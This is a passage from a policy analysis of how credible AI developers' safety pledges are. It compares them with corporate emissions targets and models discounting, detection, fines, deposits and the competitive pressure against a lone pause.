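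There are also reasons to be cautious about the reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can scrutinise the models. This objection is fair to some of the grades but does not concern the pause pledges. The institute also warns that it cannot verify what companies say and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

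According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each wanted companies in several countries to stop together on terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to pause first. If a developer replaces a pledge to pause alone with one of these conditional offers, nobody can find out whether it would have kept the original pledge. The developer has not broken that pledge in the usual sense, because the conditions for pausing may never have been met.

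### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

Companies have dropped other long-term promises in the same way. The best evidence comes from climate policy, where many firms set targets years ahead for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020, using reports the firms had submitted to CDP, an organisation that collects corporate climate data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

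Of these firms, 633 (60.8%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) failed. The other 320 (30.7%) stopped reporting on their targets before the final results were due, without having met them. Some firms had replaced these "disappeared" targets, as Jiang and colleagues call them, with more ambitious ones for later years, while others seem to have dropped them because they expected to fail. Because the firms still disclosed their emissions, the researchers could estimate the outcomes of the disappeared targets that were set as absolute amounts. They estimated that firms would have missed 63.2% of them. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of the 320 firms dropped their targets in 2020.

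The failures drew little attention. Twelve firms issued press releases about the outcomes of their targets, and all twelve had succeeded. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed, but only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and each firm had admitted its failure in its own report. The researchers found no media coverage of targets that had disappeared.

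Firms also lost little by missing their targets, even though they had benefited from announcing them. Jiang and colleagues compared firms that failed with firms that succeeded and found no significant difference in share prices, in the tone of media coverage or in shareholders' environmental proposals. Environmental ratings did not fall significantly either, except that one agency's ratings fell for firms that had missed unambitious targets. Announcing a target had brought firms better ratings and more favourable coverage, though no significant rise in their share prices.

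The exceptions suggest that publicity matters. In the days around articles with the failure in the headline, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's fell 4.2%, relative to what market movements would predict. Both firms faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are too few to show that the articles caused the falls or the proposals, but the researchers worry that the public may punish firms that admit failure more than firms that hide it. Across the full sample, firms that received more media attention for their emissions met their targets more often and were less likely to let them disappear.

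The association with disclosure laws was less clear. In countries that required environmental disclosure, fewer firms met their targets because more of the targets disappeared. Firms may find it easier to drop a target than to miss it when failure is harder to hide, or firms in other countries may have exaggerated their success.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The emissions targets resemble long-term AI promises. Companies set them voluntarily, got good publicity immediately, faced the burden of meeting them later, and reported their own results. In both cases, a company can replace a promise before the date or event that would have tested it, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the company is honestly correcting the promise or trying to avoid keeping it.

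However, emissions are much easier to measure than the danger posed by an AI model. Firms have standard methods for calculating them, and CDP asks the same questions every year. An emissions target also has an end date, so researchers can tell when a firm hasn't reported its result. A promise to pause has no such date and may never be tested. For both reasons, AI developers could probably escape their promises more easily than these firms did.

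Publicity has the opposite effect. There are only a few frontier developers, so each is more likely to be questioned about its promises. Reporters, senators and former employees all pursued OpenAI's promise of compute for safety research, whereas a similar failure by one of a thousand manufacturers would probably have gone unnoticed. However, OpenAI's case also shows that questions do not always produce an answer.

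Emissions targets also differ from a promise to pause in that few of them threaten a firm's survival, whereas a developer that pauses while its rivals continue may lose its market position. The climate figures are therefore a better guide to a promise with a steady, affordable cost, such as the example pledge, than to a promise to stop.

The climate sample probably also overstates how well companies in general keep their promises. Firms with targets for 2020 had better environmental records than other firms reporting to CDP, and the researchers left out firms that stopped reporting to CDP. They also counted a firm as a success if it met one target while another disappeared.

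### Promises that changed what companies did

There is also evidence that promises lead companies to act. Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards in 2023, before it had a model that needed them, and activated them in May 2025. The company might have built something similar anyway, since it had its own reasons to prevent misuse. But the promise came first and specified the safeguards, so this is stronger evidence than a company taking credit for work it had already done.

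The Seoul commitments probably had an effect as well. When METR first compared safety frameworks in August 2024, it studied three, and by December 2025 there were twelve. Some of this growth may be due to the law, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and the European Union's code of practice asks for similar information. Publishing a framework also does not prove that a company follows it. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic and Meta have each implemented most of their framework, but for Anthropic it relies on the company's own survey answer.

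Developers also held models back in 2026. The Future of Life Institute writes that some systems crossed thresholds that the companies themselves considered too serious for unrestricted release. It gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. The US Commerce Department ordered that model's suspension within days, but a government order is not evidence that a company keeps its promises. OpenAI reported in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, which was too late for the company to get credit in the index.

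These cases are some evidence that safety promises are more than publicity. Mythos and the OpenAI pause also show that a developer may hold back even after weakening its written pledge. But the cases are weak evidence that a developer would keep a promise to stop for as long as necessary. A developer gives up far less by pausing for two weeks than by waiting until a hard safety problem is solved. Companies also have commercial reasons not to release a model that criminals could use against their customers. Most of what outsiders know about both decisions comes from the developers.

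### A worked estimate

Eight frameworks set conditions for halting development, and the share of these pledges that were kept depends on how weakened ones are counted. If the four developers outside the institute's index left their conditions unchanged, the base rate is 100% when the four weakened pledges count as kept and 50% when they count as broken. Even the 50% is only the share of pledges that survived on paper, because there is no sign that the companies with unchanged conditions ever had to pause. These cases suggest that the text of a new pause pledge may well change before it matters, but they can't be used to estimate how often a developer would actually stop.

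The example pledge allows a better estimate because, like an emissions target, it promises a measurable amount by a fixed date. If all 320 vanished targets count as kept, firms kept 953 of 1,041, or 91.5%. If they all count as broken, the figure is 60.8%. A middle estimate assumes that 63.2% of the vanished targets would have failed, the same rate as among the vanished targets the researchers could check. That adds about 118 successes to the 633 known ones, for a total of 751, or 72.1%. Leaving out the vanished targets is an easy mistake, and it gives 633 of 721, or 88%, almost as high as counting them all as kept.

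The reader can then add what is known about AI. Let p be the share of emissions targets kept, and let w be the number of AI cases that the climate evidence is worth. If AI developers kept k of n similar promises, the combined estimate is

(w × p + k) / (w + n).

The closest AI case is OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute, so n is 1. Whether OpenAI kept the promise has not been proven, so the generous count treats it as kept and the strict count treats it as broken, as they do for the vanished targets. The middle row below also treats it as broken, because former staff's accounts suggest that it was. Choosing w is a matter of judgement, so the table shows two values.

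| Treatment of vanished targets | Emissions targets kept | Estimate for the example pledge if w = 10 | Estimate if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kept | 91.5% | 92% | 94% |
| 63.2% broken | 72.1% | 66% | 48% |
| All broken | 60.8% | 55% | 41% |

The top row is too optimistic, because most of the vanished targets that the researchers could check were on course to be missed. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore between 41% and 66%. The lower figures suit readers who doubt that climate targets tell us much about AI developers.

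The example pledge deserves a somewhat higher figure than a bare promise of the same size, because it is harder to abandon unnoticed. Missing a quarterly statement is itself a breach, so anyone tracking the pledge can mark it as broken at once, without waiting until 2031 or guessing why no statement appeared.

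## Weighing distant and uncertain benefits without common errors

The value of the example pledge depends on the chance that the developer will keep it, which someone might put at between 41% and 66%. It also depends on how much harm the safety research could prevent, how likely the research is to make the difference, and how long people must wait for the result. People easily confuse these questions or leave one out. Most of the common mistakes make late benefits look smaller than they are, and managers who have to keep a promise can make these mistakes as easily as the officials and voters who judge it.

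### Present bias

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight because it comes later. A steady discounter takes off the same percentage for every year of waiting. Someone with present bias also takes off a further amount for anything that does not happen now. Economists write this with two weights, β and δ. If u₀ is the cost or benefit that falls today, and u₁, u₂ and so on are those of later years, the person values the whole series at

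U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here δ is the weight applied for each year of delay, and β is an extra multiplier on everything later than today. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias, and a lower β means a stronger bias.

Suppose a plan costs 10 and brings a benefit of 13 a year later, and the person deciding has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.97. A year before the cost is due, both amounts lie in the future, so β reduces them equally and cancels out. The person compares a benefit of 0.97 × 13 = 12.6 with a cost of 10, and the plan looks worthwhile. On the day the cost is due, β applies only to the benefit, which is now worth 0.7 × 0.97 × 13 = 8.8. The person drops the plan, although nothing has changed except the date. They would have kept to it only if β had been about 0.8 or higher.

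The example pledge asks a developer to make this kind of choice twenty times, once a quarter. Suppose each quarter's research costs $250 million and brings the developer $325 million a year later, the same proportions as before. Managers would approve the research in the annual plan, where the benefit counts as $315 million, more than the cost. When the quarter began, the benefit would count as only $221 million, less than the cost, and they would give the chips to a product team. They might intend to catch up the next quarter, and then do the same again. This pattern could explain why OpenAI refused its safety team's requests for chips, but an ordinary change of priorities would explain the refusals equally well.

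Some survey evidence suggests that added delay reduces support for a policy more when its benefits are near than when they are already distant. In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) asked 1,067 Americans about a reform that would impose immediate costs to prevent a later funding shortfall in Social Security, the US public pension scheme. On a 100-point scale, support fell by 5.3 points when the benefits moved from 5 years away to 10, and by only 4.8 more when they moved from 10 years to 40. The second fall was not statistically significant. Many respondents did not believe the longest delay, and half of those who read "40 years" expected trouble within 20. More importantly, the survey asked each person only once, so it could not show whether people would change their minds as a cost approached.

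To correct for present bias, a reader should compare the cost and the benefit as they would look from a date before either occurs, which amounts to setting β to 1. A drafter can make the developer do the same by requiring it to decide early. The 30-day booking rule in the example pledge may come too late if managers already think of next month's chips as theirs. A rule that fixed each quarter's allocation a year in advance would be safer.

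### Doubt mistaken for impatience

A person who prefers a benefit in 5 years to the same benefit in 40 may be impatient, or may doubt that the later benefit will ever arrive. Jacobs and Matthews designed their survey to distinguish these two reasons. Every respondent read that, without reform, a shortage would eventually force the government to raise taxes by $300 a year and cut pensions by the same amount, and that smaller sacrifices now would prevent this. The researchers randomly varied the date of the shortage and asked respondents whether people in government waste a lot of tax money.

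Overall, support was 10 points higher for benefits 5 years away than for benefits 40 years away. Trust in government made a large difference to the gap in willingness to pay. Among respondents who had read no assurance that the plan would work, those who thought the government wasted a lot of money were 18 points less willing to pay for the more distant benefit than for the nearer one, while those who trusted the government with money showed no detectable drop.

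Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, added a second round of interviews from later in 2008 and concluded that much of the public's discounting came from uncertainty. People doubted that the policy would work as planned and that later politicians would stick to it. The researchers found little evidence of impatience. In a summary for general readers, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) add that telling people the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" significantly reduced the effect of delay. In the first round alone, this assurance had made no detectable difference to how delay affected overall support.

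The result about trust is less certain than the result about delay. In the 2008 analysis, the trust result appeared with only one of three questions about trust, and it was clear for only one of three measures of support. The researchers also could not assign trust at random, so people who trust the government with money may differ in other ways that make them patient.

*Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) cites an experiment in Finland that found people more patient than many researchers had assumed. Its 830 participants each saw seven pairs of imaginary policies and chose one from each pair. In this design, known as a conjoint experiment, the policies differed at random in several features, including cost, timing and certainty. Benefits in 5 to 10 years were as popular as benefits within 2 years, contrary to what present bias would predict. A delay of 20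 to 30 years made people 3.7 percentage points less likely to choose a policy, whereas a large tax increase made them about 19 points less likely.

Unlike Jacobs and Matthews, the Finnish experiment detected no effect of political trust, but this is weak evidence that trust is irrelevant. The Finnish researchers measured trust in parliament, politicians and parties, while the American result depended on trust in how the government handles money. Only 87 of the Finnish respondents had high trust. Each policy also came with a statement of how likely it was to work, which may have settled the doubts that trust would otherwise influence. The experiment is still good evidence that people can be patient.

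Barnfield tested another explanation, that people care mainly about benefits they will live to see. In his conjoint experiment, 2,405 people in Britain chose between policies that would save lives at different dates, up to a century ahead. Respondents aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if it paid off in 50 years instead of 10, and 32 points less likely if it paid off in 100. However, support did not drop especially sharply once respondents could expect to be dead. Barnfield concludes that selfishness does not drive the discounting and suspects that uncertainty does, although the experiment did not test that directly.

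If doubt is the problem, changing who controls the money should change support. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, tested this in three experiments with representative samples of Americans. One asked about a higher petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, the researchers' summary, reports that support was a third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than if Congress would. Among conservatives, naming local governments instead of Congress doubled support. In the other experiments, people were more willing to pay if the tax went into a separate fund with a fixed purpose. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them.

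These results suggest that a developer would win more confidence by setting chips aside for a named purpose than by appointing independent people to oversee a general budget. But the experiments measured confidence, which an arrangement can inspire without protecting the money. Critics of Social Security's trust fund, for example, call it an accounting fiction. A drafter should therefore choose safeguards that make delivery more likely and treat any gain in public support as a bonus.

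Estimating the delay and the chance of delivery separately corrects this error. Suppose a promise should bring a benefit worth 100 in ten years. At a steady discount of 3% a year, that benefit is worth 74 today. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the developer abandons the promise, only 60% of such promises survive to the tenth year, and the value falls to about 45. An observer who combined the two effects would see a discount of about 8% a year and might attribute it all to impatience. Yet better safeguards could cut the yearly chance of abandonment to, say, 1%, which would raise the value to 67 even if people were no more patient.

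### Prevention that nobody sees

People may give no credit for a benefit, even once it arrives, if it consists of something not happening. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined federal disaster spending and presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings between elections. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, brought no detectable gain in votes.

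Yet preparedness was a much better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over time, though they note that this is an average and that the next project might do less good if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

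The paper's tests suggest that who received the money mattered more to voters than when it was spent, although its title emphasises myopia. Short-sighted voters should have rewarded spending just before an election more than earlier spending, but the estimated effects were similar. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Preparedness spending also goes mostly to shared goods, so it may win few votes partly because no individual receives a payment.

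Later researchers have questioned whether voters are indifferent to prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Extra spending on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief.

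People may overstate their support for prevention in surveys because they know it is the sensible answer, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven measures on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures put to them in this way over a similar period. The difference means little with so few cases, and politicians may have chosen favourable moments, such as after a flood. But the votes show that people will often pay for prevention when asked directly.

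Election results in France look more like what Healy and Malhotra found. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French towns whose mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster significantly reduced a mayor's chances of winning. Prevention plans could reduce the damage to a town's budget, but voters did not reward mayors for them.

These findings are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. In the survey, Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done, but in an ordinary election most voters would not know. Politicians may make this worse, because legislators typically assume that the public cares more about help after a disaster and so have little reason to publicise preparedness, according to 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Short,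 who co-wrote the survey, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if, among other things, officials explain which losses the spending would avoid.

AI safety research has an extreme form of this problem, because a model that never causes a disaster looks the same whether the research prevented one or the danger was never real. A developer may therefore get more credit for announcing a pledge than for keeping it, as firms did with their climate targets. The correction is to estimate what would have happened without the research and count the difference. The example pledge helps only a little, because its quarterly statements cover hours reserved but not harm avoided. A drafter could also require the developer to publish serious faults that its researchers found and fixed before release, but researchers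 might then favour work that finds countable faults over slower work that matters more.

### Small chances and large numbers

The worst outcomes that safety research might prevent are also unlikely in any one year, and people tend to treat a small chance as zero. For example, the economist Howard Kunreuther and others found that few Americans bought insurance against floods and similar disasters, and that the share was not growing. Healy and Malhotra, who review this work, report that only 20% to 27% of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997.

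Low take-up shows that people prepare too little for rare disasters more clearly than it shows why. Some households may have ignored the risk, but others may have found the insurance too expensive or expected the government to rescue them. That expectation would have been reasonable, because Kunreuther also found that government relief often makes up for missing insurance.

A small yearly risk is harder to dismiss when the same risk is stated over the whole period that matters. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. Over the five years of the example pledge, the same yearly chance comes to about 5%.

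A related error is insensitivity to scale, which means responding to the kind of benefit while barely noticing its size. Jacobs and Matthews found signs of this in their Social Security survey. In some versions of the brief, the benefit grew with the wait, so that the sacrifice always earned 2.9% a year. In other versions the benefit stayed the same, and the return fell from about 15% a year with a 5-year wait to about 2% with a 40-year wait. Respondents should have minded the delay less when the benefit grew, but Jacobs and Matthews detected no difference. Respondents may not have noticed the returns, or the arithmetic may have been too hard.

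In Barnfield's experiment, by contrast, size mattered more than timing. People much preferred a policy that would save 100,000 lives in the distant future to one that would save 500 within their lifetime. One likely reason is that they saw the two policies side by side, with the number of lives stated for each, whereas Jacobs and Matthews showed each person a single reform and left them to work out the return. Barnfield's result shows only that people prefer the larger number, not whether they gave 100,000 lives anything like 200 times the weight of 500.

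Someone judging a promise should put a number on its benefit and compare it with an alternative. Otherwise, an official might treat two pledges as equal because both "reduce catastrophic risk", even though one would reduce it ten times as much. Multiplying a harm's size by its probability also keeps the official from overlooking a smaller, far more likely harm because a very unlikely one is more frightening.

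### Whether discounting is an error at all

There is a good argument that some discounting is wrong. If two policies are equally certain to save the same number of lives, it is hard to see why the later lives should count for less. Yet Barnfield's respondents preferred earlier rescues even when all the dates lay beyond their lifetimes. On this view, the public undervalues long-term safety, and so will officials who follow public opinion.

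However, Barnfield's descriptions did not guarantee that the lives would be saved, and a forecast about the next century deserves less confidence than one about the next decade. Distant promises also deserve less confidence. OpenAI's compute promise and the vanished climate targets are evidence for giving a developer's five-year promise much less weight than a cheque today.

Delay also reduces the value of a benefit for reasons other than impatience. Money spent on one project could have earned a return elsewhere, and the project's results may wear out. When Healy and Malhotra valued preparedness, they allowed 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear. Safety research may lose its value faster than a flood wall if a method that works on this year's models fails on their successors.

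Discounting a weak promise heavily is usually sound. It becomes an error when someone counts the same doubt twice, first by lowering the chance of delivery and again by raising the discount rate. Another error is to apply the doubt that weak promises deserve to a well-secured one. In the first round of the Social Security survey, telling people that experts agreed the plan would work raised their estimate of its success by only 4 points on a 100-point scale. The small rise is understandable, because they had been given only an assurance. Signed quarterly statements and an auditor's access to computing logs should change a reader's estimate much more.

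All of these experiments concerned government policies. People may trust an AI company more or less than a legislature, so the public could discount a developer's pledge by quite a different amount. In both cases, discounting a benefit because it is delayed is distinct from discounting it because people doubt it will arrive.

### A worksheet for the example pledge

The worksheet estimates four things separately: the size of the benefit (B), the probability that the promised action makes the difference (p), the delay in years (t) and the chance of delivery (d). The value of the promise today is

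V = B × p × δᵗ × d.

The formula omits β because its purpose is to judge the promise without present bias. For the example pledge, suppose that carrying out the research would reduce the chance of an AI disaster by one percentage point, and that the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage. Both numbers are invented, and a real user would have to defend their own. Suppose also that the benefit arrives on average eight years after the pledge begins.

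| Item | Entry | Basis | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of benefit | $1 trillion | Invented | $1 trillion |
| Probability of making the difference | 1% | Invented | $10 billion |
| Delay | 8 years, a weight of 0.78 | Steady discount with δ = 0.97 | $7.8 billion |
| Chance of delivery | 41% to 66% | Record of earlier promises | $3.2 billion to $5.2 billion |

Outsiders should rely on the last line when they decide what to offer in return. If a government's concessions would cost the public $4 billion, the pledge would justify them only if the chance of delivery were at least 51%. That threshold lies within the estimated range, so the government should ask for stronger safeguards before it agrees.

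Whether the research is worth doing is a separate question. The developer pays the full cost only if it keeps the pledge, so the cost should be compared with the $7.8 billion before that figure is reduced for the chance of a broken promise. At the same discount rate, the $5 billion of compute, spread over five years, has a present value of about $4.6 billion. The research is therefore worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than about 0.6 percentage points, assuming none of it would have happened without the pledge. If the developer would have done some of it anyway, that part counts toward neither the benefit nor the cost.

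The table also shows which numbers are most worth debating. If the research lowered the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, its value would fall to a tenth. Healy and Malhotra's rates for interest and wear would lower the weight for delay from 0.78 to 0.46, a much smaller change. Moving from the top to the bottom of the range for delivery has a similar effect. Rounding a 1% chance down to zero is therefore a far bigger mistake than picking a slightly wrong discount rate.

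The worksheet treats a broken pledge as worthless, but a developer that breaks its pledge might still reserve 5% of its chips instead of the promised 10%. If every broken pledge still delivered half the benefit, the value would rise to between $5.5 billion and $6.5 billion, though OpenAI's case is a reason not to assume this.

The other refinement lowers the estimate. Multiplying the four items is correct only if the chance of delivery is the same whether or not the research is needed. But a developer in a close race with competitors may be more likely both to build something dangerous and to take chips away from safety research. In that case, the user should enter the chance that the developer keeps its pledge during such a race, which may be well below 41%.

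## Testing whether the developer will still want to keep the promise

Past promises are a rough guide to how often companies keep their word, but when a promise falls due, each developer will decide whether to keep it based on its own circumstances. An outsider can anticipate that decision by comparing what the developer would gain from breaking the promise with what it would expect to lose in trust, penalties, or both.

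### When reputation is enough

Let g be the one-time gain from breaking the promise and v the yearly value of being trusted, which might come from easier recruitment, new contracts and regulators who hold back. Suppose outsiders who discover a breach never trust the developer again. The developer then loses v every year, starting a year later. At a discount rate of r, the first year's loss is worth v/(1+r) today, the next year's is worth v/(1+r)², and the endless series adds up to v/r. Outsiders discover the breach only with probability p, the detection probability, so the expected loss is p times that sum. A developer that cares only about money will keep the promise if

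g ≤ p · v/r.

The example pledge reserves $1 billion of compute a year, so a developer that secretly diverted half of it to its products for a year would gain $500 million. Suppose trust is worth $200 million a year and r is 15%, both invented figures. All future trust is then worth $1.33 billion today. If the detection probability is 0.3, the expected loss is $400 million and breaking the pledge is profitable. If it is 0.5, the expected loss is $667 million and the developer is better off keeping the pledge. The gain and the expected loss are equal at a detection probability of 0.375.

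A detection probability of 0.5 may still be too low, because the formula assumes that outsiders discover the breach immediately and that trust stays valuable forever. If discovery took three years, the expected loss would fall from $667 million to $438 million, which is less than the gain. A developer might also expect the race to be over in five years and the winner to need no one's trust after that. Five years of trust are worth only $670 million, so this developer would keep the promise only if the detection probability was at least about 0.75.

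The value of trust may also be smaller than companies suggest. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in share prices between firms that missed their climate targets and firms that met them. Before assuming a large v, an outsider should therefore look for specific things the developer would lose after a breach, such as contracts that customers could cancel.

The gain also changes over time, especially if a rival is close behind. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anyone testing a promise to pause should estimate g for the day a model reaches the trigger, when g will probably be far higher than on the day the promise was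 announced.

### How large a penalty has to be

A fine can deter a breach that reputation does not. Suppose the developer pays a fine F, but only if somebody discovers the breach, and only T years after committing it. The expected cost today is p·F/(1+r)^T. The fine deters the breach if this is at least as large as g, which means

F ≥ g(1+r)^T / p.

With the same $500 million gain, a detection probability of 0.3 and a delay of three years, the fine must be about $2.5 billion, or five times the gain. Delay alone would raise the necessary fine from $500 million to $760 million, and poor detection alone would raise it to $1.67 billion, but the two effects multiply when combined.

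| Detection probability | Fine paid at once | Fine paid after 3 years | Fine paid after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.56 billion | $0.84 billion | $1.12 billion |
| 30% | $1.67 billion | $2.53 billion | $3.35 billion |
| 10% | $5.00 billion | $7.60 billion | $10.06 billion |

Raising the chance of detection from 30% to 90% cuts the necessary fine by two thirds, while removing a three-year delay cuts it by only one third. A drafter who can improve only one should usually choose detection. Fines of several billion dollars are far above those in today's state AI laws, and they deter only a developer that could pay them.

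The fine can be smaller if the developer would also lose trust. In the three-year case, lost trust accounts for $1.33 billion of the necessary $2.53 billion, so a fine of $1.2 billion would be enough.

The example pledge has a built-in penalty, because the developer must make up one and a half times any missing hours. A developer that diverted $500 million of compute would owe $750 million. Assuming this fell due after about half a year, it would deter the diversion only if the chance of detection was at least 71%. That is realistic if the quarterly statements are honest, but a developer that meant to cheat would also falsify them.

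### Effort moves to what others can measure

A large fine creates another problem if the developer can satisfy the wording of a promise without achieving its purpose. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides time between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the simplest version, an hour is equally tiring on any task, so the worker spends every hour on whichever task pays more, and divides time between two tasks only if they pay the same. The employer cannot reward a task it cannot measure, so any reward for a measured task draws all the effort away from the unmeasured one. One of the paper's examples is a teacher paid by pupils' test scores, who may stop encouraging curiosity. The employer may do better to pay a fixed wage and rely on the worker's own interest in the job.

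An auditor can count the chip-hours in the example pledge but cannot easily measure how much the research reduces danger. A developer facing a $2.5 billion fine for falling short on hours will supply the hours. But it could fill them with repetitive experiments and move its best researchers to product work, and its quarterly statements would still be correct.

Incentives can also distort what a developer tries to find out. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company therefore had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. Replacing pauses with published risk reports gives a company less to lose by being frank, but it can also write a report that reveals little. In *On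 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could specify such a report in a way an unwilling company could not game. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one framework to comply with California's law and another as its real policy.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could do this by giving its safety researchers no product targets. The drafter could also keep the penalty for falling short on hours moderate and have outside experts judge a sample of the research. Their judgement would be less exact than a count of hours, but it would give the developer some reason to care about quality.

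### Deposits, signals, pay and control

A developer can make its promise more believable by changing its own incentives in advance. For example, it can give a third party a deposit that it forfeits if a breach is proven. Nobody then has to collect a fine from an unwilling or bankrupt company. Delay also matters less, because the developer would lose the interest earned on the deposit too.

However, a deposit ties up money even if the developer is honest. Suppose the account earns 4% a year while the developer could earn 15% elsewhere. With a detection probability of 0.3 and a delay of three years, the deposit would have to be about $2.25 billion. The lower return would cost the developer $248 million a year, more than the $200 million that trust is worth, so it would do better to promise nothing. If auditors could raise the detection probability to 0.9 and reach a verdict within six months,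 a $584 million deposit would be enough and would cost the developer $64 million a year. Deposits are therefore practical mainly for promises that outsiders can already check fairly well.

A costly signal, by contrast, is meant to show whether the developer making the promise is sincere. It works only if the trust it earns makes it worth sending for a sincere developer but not for an insincere one. A large donation to charity would fail this test because both kinds of developer would pay the same amount. Inviting outside evaluators to work inside the company is more informative, because a developer that was diverting chips would also risk being caught.

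In September 2026 Anthropic promised to do this, and Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) called the promise credible because it costs money, compromises confidentiality and restricts managers. However, the company makes most of these sacrifices only when it grants access. OpenAI gave up little by announcing a matching pledge, and thezvi finds that neither company has given its evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. Outsiders should give companies much more credit for access that evaluators have received than for access that the companies have only promised.

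Pay can change the incentives of the person who makes the decision. An executive who earns a bonus for a successful product may gain personally from taking safety researchers' chips, even if the company loses. The company could make part of that bonus depend on a clean audit. That part would be tiny compared with a $2.5 billion fine, because it only has to outweigh one person's gain. The company should pay it only after auditors have had time to find a breach, or the executive could collect it and leave. The measurement problem also applies to pay, because a bonus for reserved chip hours doesn't improve the quality of the research.

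Finally, a developer can give someone else control over the decision. For the example pledge, an outside trustee could assign the reserved chips, so no product team could use them without the trustee's consent. This makes the pledge harder to break and a breach much easier to detect.

Anthropic has given limited powers of this kind to its Long Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. When Anthropic defends a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models, the Trust and the board must both approve the risk report, as Williams and Freund describe. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself. Control protects a promise only if the developer cannot take that control back when the promise becomes inconvenient, and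 only if the people who hold it do not gain from a breach.

Of the four options, a trustee with control over the chips would help most with the example pledge. A modest deposit could cover false accounting that the trustee missed, and pay incentives would be a cheap addition. Signals are more useful for choosing which developer to trust than for making one keep its promise later.

### The argument that a lone pause hands the lead to others

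Developers often argue that the gain from breaking a promise depends on what competitors do, which the analysis so far has left out. They say a careful company that stops alone only lets others overtake it. Anthropic gives this as the main reason for dropping its promise to pause. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

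A payoff table in invented units makes the assumptions easier to examine. Suppose that if two developers, A and B, both pause, each gains safety worth 6 and loses 2 from delayed revenue. If only one pauses, nobody is safer, as the argument assumes, and business worth 6 shifts from the developer that pauses to the one that continues.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −8, B gets 6 |
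| A continues | A gets 6, B gets −8 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and 6 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −8 by pausing and 0 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to AI developers.

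The result depends on how much the lead is worth. If a lone pause shifted business worth only 3, A would get 4 by pausing alongside B and 3 by continuing. Each developer would still lose 5 by pausing alone, so it would want to pause only if it was at least 83% sure that the other would too. Reliable inspection might then be all that the developers need. In the original table, they also need an expected penalty of more than 2 for continuing.

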